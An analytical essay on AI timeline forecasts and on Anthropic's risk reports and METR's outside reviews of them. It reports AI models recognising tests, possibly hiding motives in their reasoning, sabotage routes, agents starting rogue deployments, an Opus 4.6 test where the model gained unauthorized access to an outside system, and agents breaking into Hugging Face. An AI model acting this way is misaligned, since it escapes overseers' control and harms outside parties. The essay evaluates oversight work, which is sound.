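| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's two models move to February 2029 and March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | New model, with dates three to five years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
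| August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027 |

The April 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August 2026, the forecasters have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, an assumption they admit they had not made clear before.

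Newspapers exaggerated the December change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the scenario's 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo pointed out that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still".

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain the sharp turn in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

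Forecasters should revise their forecasts as news arrives, but if they consistently move in the same direction, they should have anticipated the change. These forecasts moved later twice in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. A consistent forecaster should also expect to move only a limited amount. If she gives an event a probability p, the squares of all her later changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave automated coding by the end of 2027 a 40% chance, and then moved to 25%, 35%, 50% and 80%. The expected total is 0.24, and her changes so far add up to 0.145. Moving from 80% to the outcome would bring the total to 0.185 if the event happens and 0.785 if it doesn't, so she would exceed the expected total only if 2027 ends without an automated coder. Even then, a single total is only weak evidence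 of overreaction.

The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their number. The May 2025 revision, five weeks after publication, and the December one mostly corrected the model, which counts against the original. The November 2026 revision responded to news, and other forecasters had moved the same way that year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes its author nearly doubling his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that after the METR report Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, but also that many people were skeptical.

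The November revision still deserves some caution. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3 times, in which case AI would have sped up progress only about 1.2 times. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7 times by that month. One of the new estimates keeps only the simulated runs that match METR's figure and gets a median of February 2027, so it relies on the rarest runs of a model that had just failed. The simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

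If the new dates are right, the 2025 corrections made the forecast less accurate. The bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and the replacement model predicted later dates largely because it assumed a smaller speedup. METR's estimate suggests that the speedup was in fact large. Even so, the original formula was wrong, and nobody had a reason to keep it in 2025.

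In August, Lifland wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he was glad he had chosen 2030 over his old model's December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027, which would make the model's date more accurate than 2030. Until the question resolves, both comparisons are weak evidence about which date was better.

### Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027

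Anthropic published an even earlier date with far less support. In March 2025 it wrote, in recommendations to the White House for an AI action plan, that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on their own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

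Nobody can call the forecast inaccurate yet, because it is early December 2026 and "early 2027" presumably runs to about March or April. Even then, people could still disagree about whether the forecast was right, because a system might "emerge" inside the company months before the public sees it, and Anthropic didn't say how to compare an AI with a Nobel Prize winner across most disciplines.

In November, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These figures are a rough guide to the odds of Anthropic's forecast, since they use a stricter standard but allow most of an extra year. Anthropic's forecast could still come true, but people with very short timelines apparently don't assume it will.

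Anthropic attached no probability to the date, which limits what we could conclude from a miss. Suppose a skeptic had given the event a 10% chance. A miss would favor the skeptic by a little over 2 to 1 if Anthropic's "expect" meant 60%, and by 9 to 1 if it meant 90%.

Readers can already judge how well the forecast was supported and how confidently it was worded. Anthropic released no model with its date, so outsiders can't examine one as titotal did for AI 2027. The recommendations attributed the expectation to "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might take much longer. Anthropic turned an early possibility into an expectation and left out the qualification, in a document meant to guide government policy. That was a fault in March 2025, even if the systems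 do arrive on time.

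## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic released no supporting argument for its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, but it has argued at length that its existing models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 it published a pilot risk report together with a review by METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator. It has published more risk reports since, and METR has reviewed several of them.

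In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This excludes harm from people deliberately misusing a model. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when it began the report, was "very low, but not completely negligible".

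Anthropic's main claims were that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks to carry out an elaborate plan, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. Anthropic didn't think these claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine specific routes to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research or a government's decisions.

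### What "very low" leaves out

Anthropic gave no probability because its staff did not understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a number. Its "very low" could therefore mean one in a thousand or one in ten million. The intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for chances of 5% to 20%, which is presumably far higher than Anthropic had in mind. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one in 10,000 chance of it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and a one in ten million chance amounts to 800.

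Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four kinds of risk, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The size of the number behind each rating matters because Anthropic uses the ratings to justify its conduct. With them in mind, it concluded that its continued work on AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but readers can't check that test because it has no numbers in it.

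A probability also needs a stated scope, such as one model or the whole industry. If "very low" means one in 1,000 for each new model, and the industry releases fifty comparable models in a year, the total risk is about 5%, assuming the risks are independent. Anthropic partly addressed this in February by distinguishing the risk its own models add from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Its example of a very large effect was sabotage that made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, but it didn't give the starting probability. A 50% increase could mean half a percentage point on top of 1% or ten points on top of 20%.

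Risk estimates given in words can also hide changes. Anthropic described the risk from Opus 4 in October 2025 and from the more capable Opus 4.6 four months later with nearly the same phrase, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it thought the risk had stayed the same or grown tenfold.

### What METR saw and how it graded

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text of its draft, a critical review by one of its own teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its review depended on, such as that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would conceal a relevant ability. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review.

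The checklist exposed at least one error that no reader of the public version could have caught. Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This mattered because written reasoning is weaker evidence of a model's motives if training has discouraged the model from revealing them. Anthropic revised parts of the report.

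Anthropic removed some technical details from the public version, mostly about how it trains its models. METR compared the two versions and thought the cuts were reasonable. The only cuts that affected METR's conclusions concerned differences between the models, including estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not verify those estimates.

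METR then graded each major claim separately on whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. For example, on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning, METR found the information sufficient and mostly agreed, but saw a problem in the reasoning because it thought a model might learn to conceal a bad motive by habit, without reasoning about it.

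| METR's review | Risk assessed | Did METR agree with the rating? | METR's opinion of the supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Good enough overall, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several claims weak without more analysis |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Yes | Inadequate |

The first row is a little flattering to Anthropic. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic fixed many of them before publication. This improved the report but made the company's unaided work harder to judge. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one that took the corrections into account, and advised people to read the former.

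METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) is more critical than the pilot review. METR worried that Opus 4.6 could sometimes tell when it was being tested, which would make good behavior in tests less reassuring. The tests had also missed some minor misbehavior that METR knew about, so they might have missed more. METR still accepted the risk estimate of "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

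### A survey of sixteen employees

The May 2026 review covers a different danger. If AI could do most research and development, technology might advance so fast that it upset the balance of power between countries, or people lost control of it. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research and development. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

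Anthropic's tests no longer clearly showed that Opus 4.6 lacked the abilities of an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, the model was at or near the top of the scale. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided in advance that only a score below 0.6 would rule out those abilities. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to Anthropic, none of the participants believed it could.

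Anthropic shared the questions with METR, which found several faults in them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Sixteen identical answers therefore could not show that the probability was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

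METR considered the sample size a smaller problem. Even if 17% of the company's technical staff had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about one time in twenty.

The framing may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and Anthropic told staff in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

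Five of the sixteen had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But if a company asks people to reconsider only when they give the worrying answer, the number of worrying answers is likely only to fall.

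One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted this as a "no". METR's more accurate summary was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and METR dropped the complaint from its updated review.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down. The same mistake in the survey would make a model look more capable than it is, so not every weakness in the survey favored Anthropic.

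Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument. Progress might still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the research direction. Showing that Opus 4.6 can't entirely replace a researcher doesn't rule out such progress. METR rated itself "uncertain" on whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

### Accepting the rating without accepting the case

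METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence in February left a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate such a field, and that if it could, there was a one-in-ten chance that nobody would have noticed by late April. If nobody had noticed by then, the 10% would fall to about 1%. Anthropic gave the same rating in both months, but with these numbers it would have been overconfident in February and nearly right in April.

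Evidence from March and April can't justify a rating that Anthropic gave in February, though the company may have had good private reasons for it at the time. Anthropic later sent METR more material, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. But METR still needed outside evidence before it could call the risk very low. This makes a fairly strong case that Anthropic was too confident in February, although METR did not see everything the company knew.

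Months of use without apparent problems are better evidence about some dangers than others, because people would soon notice a model that could do the work of a whole research team but might miss rare misbehavior. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to an outside party's real computer system during a test in January. The model's instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic discovered the incident only in August, while collecting records to share with METR.

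This doesn't contradict METR's March statement, which was about the model's public use. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as severe as the four it had already identified. But an incident in these tests had gone undetected for seven months, so the lack of known incidents during that time didn't show that none had occurred.

### How much a reviewer's agreement is worth

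METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews. That is weaker support than it sounds, because METR depended on the company for access and much of its evidence. Suppose METR would endorse a "very low" rating 95% of the time when the rating is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. An endorsement would then raise the odds that the rating is right by a factor of less than 1.4. METR's criticisms deserve more weight, since a reviewer who needs a company's cooperation has little reason to invent faults.

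Anthropic could also veto publication of the May review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR hopes that future agreements will allow only redactions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften the review without being asked.

Another limit is that the reviewer starts from a case the company built. In 2025, METR accepted that low risk on Anthropic's nine routes indicated low sabotage risk overall. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes a similar step in the company's August 2026 report, which lists eight routes. He argues that if Anthropic planned its defenses around those eight dangers, its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a danger it hadn't thought of. He also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, most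 of the harm he saw was incidental to what they were trying to do.

Reviewers and companies can also share assumptions, because few people work on these questions. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped write the AI 2027 timelines forecast, is an author of one of METR's later reviews. METR's staff evidently take AI risk seriously, but they could be worried about the same few scenarios as Anthropic's staff. The Lewis group at least included both critics and defenders of the reactor study.

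### METR's assessment of four companies

METR avoided some of these limits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it chose the question itself. The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how its staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

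It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months.

This sounds more alarming than the "very low but not negligible" sabotage risk that Anthropic reported around the same time. The two findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment might never contribute to a catastrophe. Neither "plausibly" nor "very low" is a probability, but METR's assessment is easier to test because it makes a prediction about the coming months and names an event that investigators could recognize if it happened.

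METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish its report, but they could withhold their private information. They could also leave the project without METR disclosing it, until they approved the use of that information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and the published results could make the industry look safer than it is. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It says its work depends on good relationships with them, and it stands by its conclusions.

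### The August 2026 report and the November update

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low rather than very low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. By then it also rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February.

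Becoming less certain is a good reason to raise an estimate of a small risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. Someone who is 90% confident in the argument should put the risk at about 0.11%. If her confidence drops to 70%, her estimate should rise to about 0.31%, even though her estimate for each case hasn't changed. Mowshowitz, who criticizes many of the individual claims, thinks "low" is the right rating for this reason.

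Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the assessment's limitations, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. In another section, Claude reviews the assessment, but as Anthropic's own model it is hardly an outside reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

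METR reviewed two parts of the report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could again have vetoed publication.

METR had much more access for its other review, and Anthropic could redact only private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more useful than one about the word "low", because the company sets the threshold for itself and outsiders can check it. It is less useful if the company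 keeps changing the threshold, and Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

In November Anthropic released another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Anthropic assessed the model's alignment risk by updating its earlier assessment. Any weakness in the August argument therefore carries over unless Anthropic corrected it. The system card also includes a report by METR on the new model's capabilities.

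### Auditors by December 31

Outside review is about to become more common. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

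Anthropic had already gone further in some respects. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. The access should reduce METR's reliance on summaries and volunteers, but it may also bring the reviewers closer to the people whose work they are judging.

Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would consider pooled or government funding better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The announcement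 concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The White House says the auditors' task is to "monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by checking whether a company follows its own rules, without assessing whether the evidence supports a risk rating of "low". None of the published commitments requires auditors to review a company's risk estimates or publish their findings.
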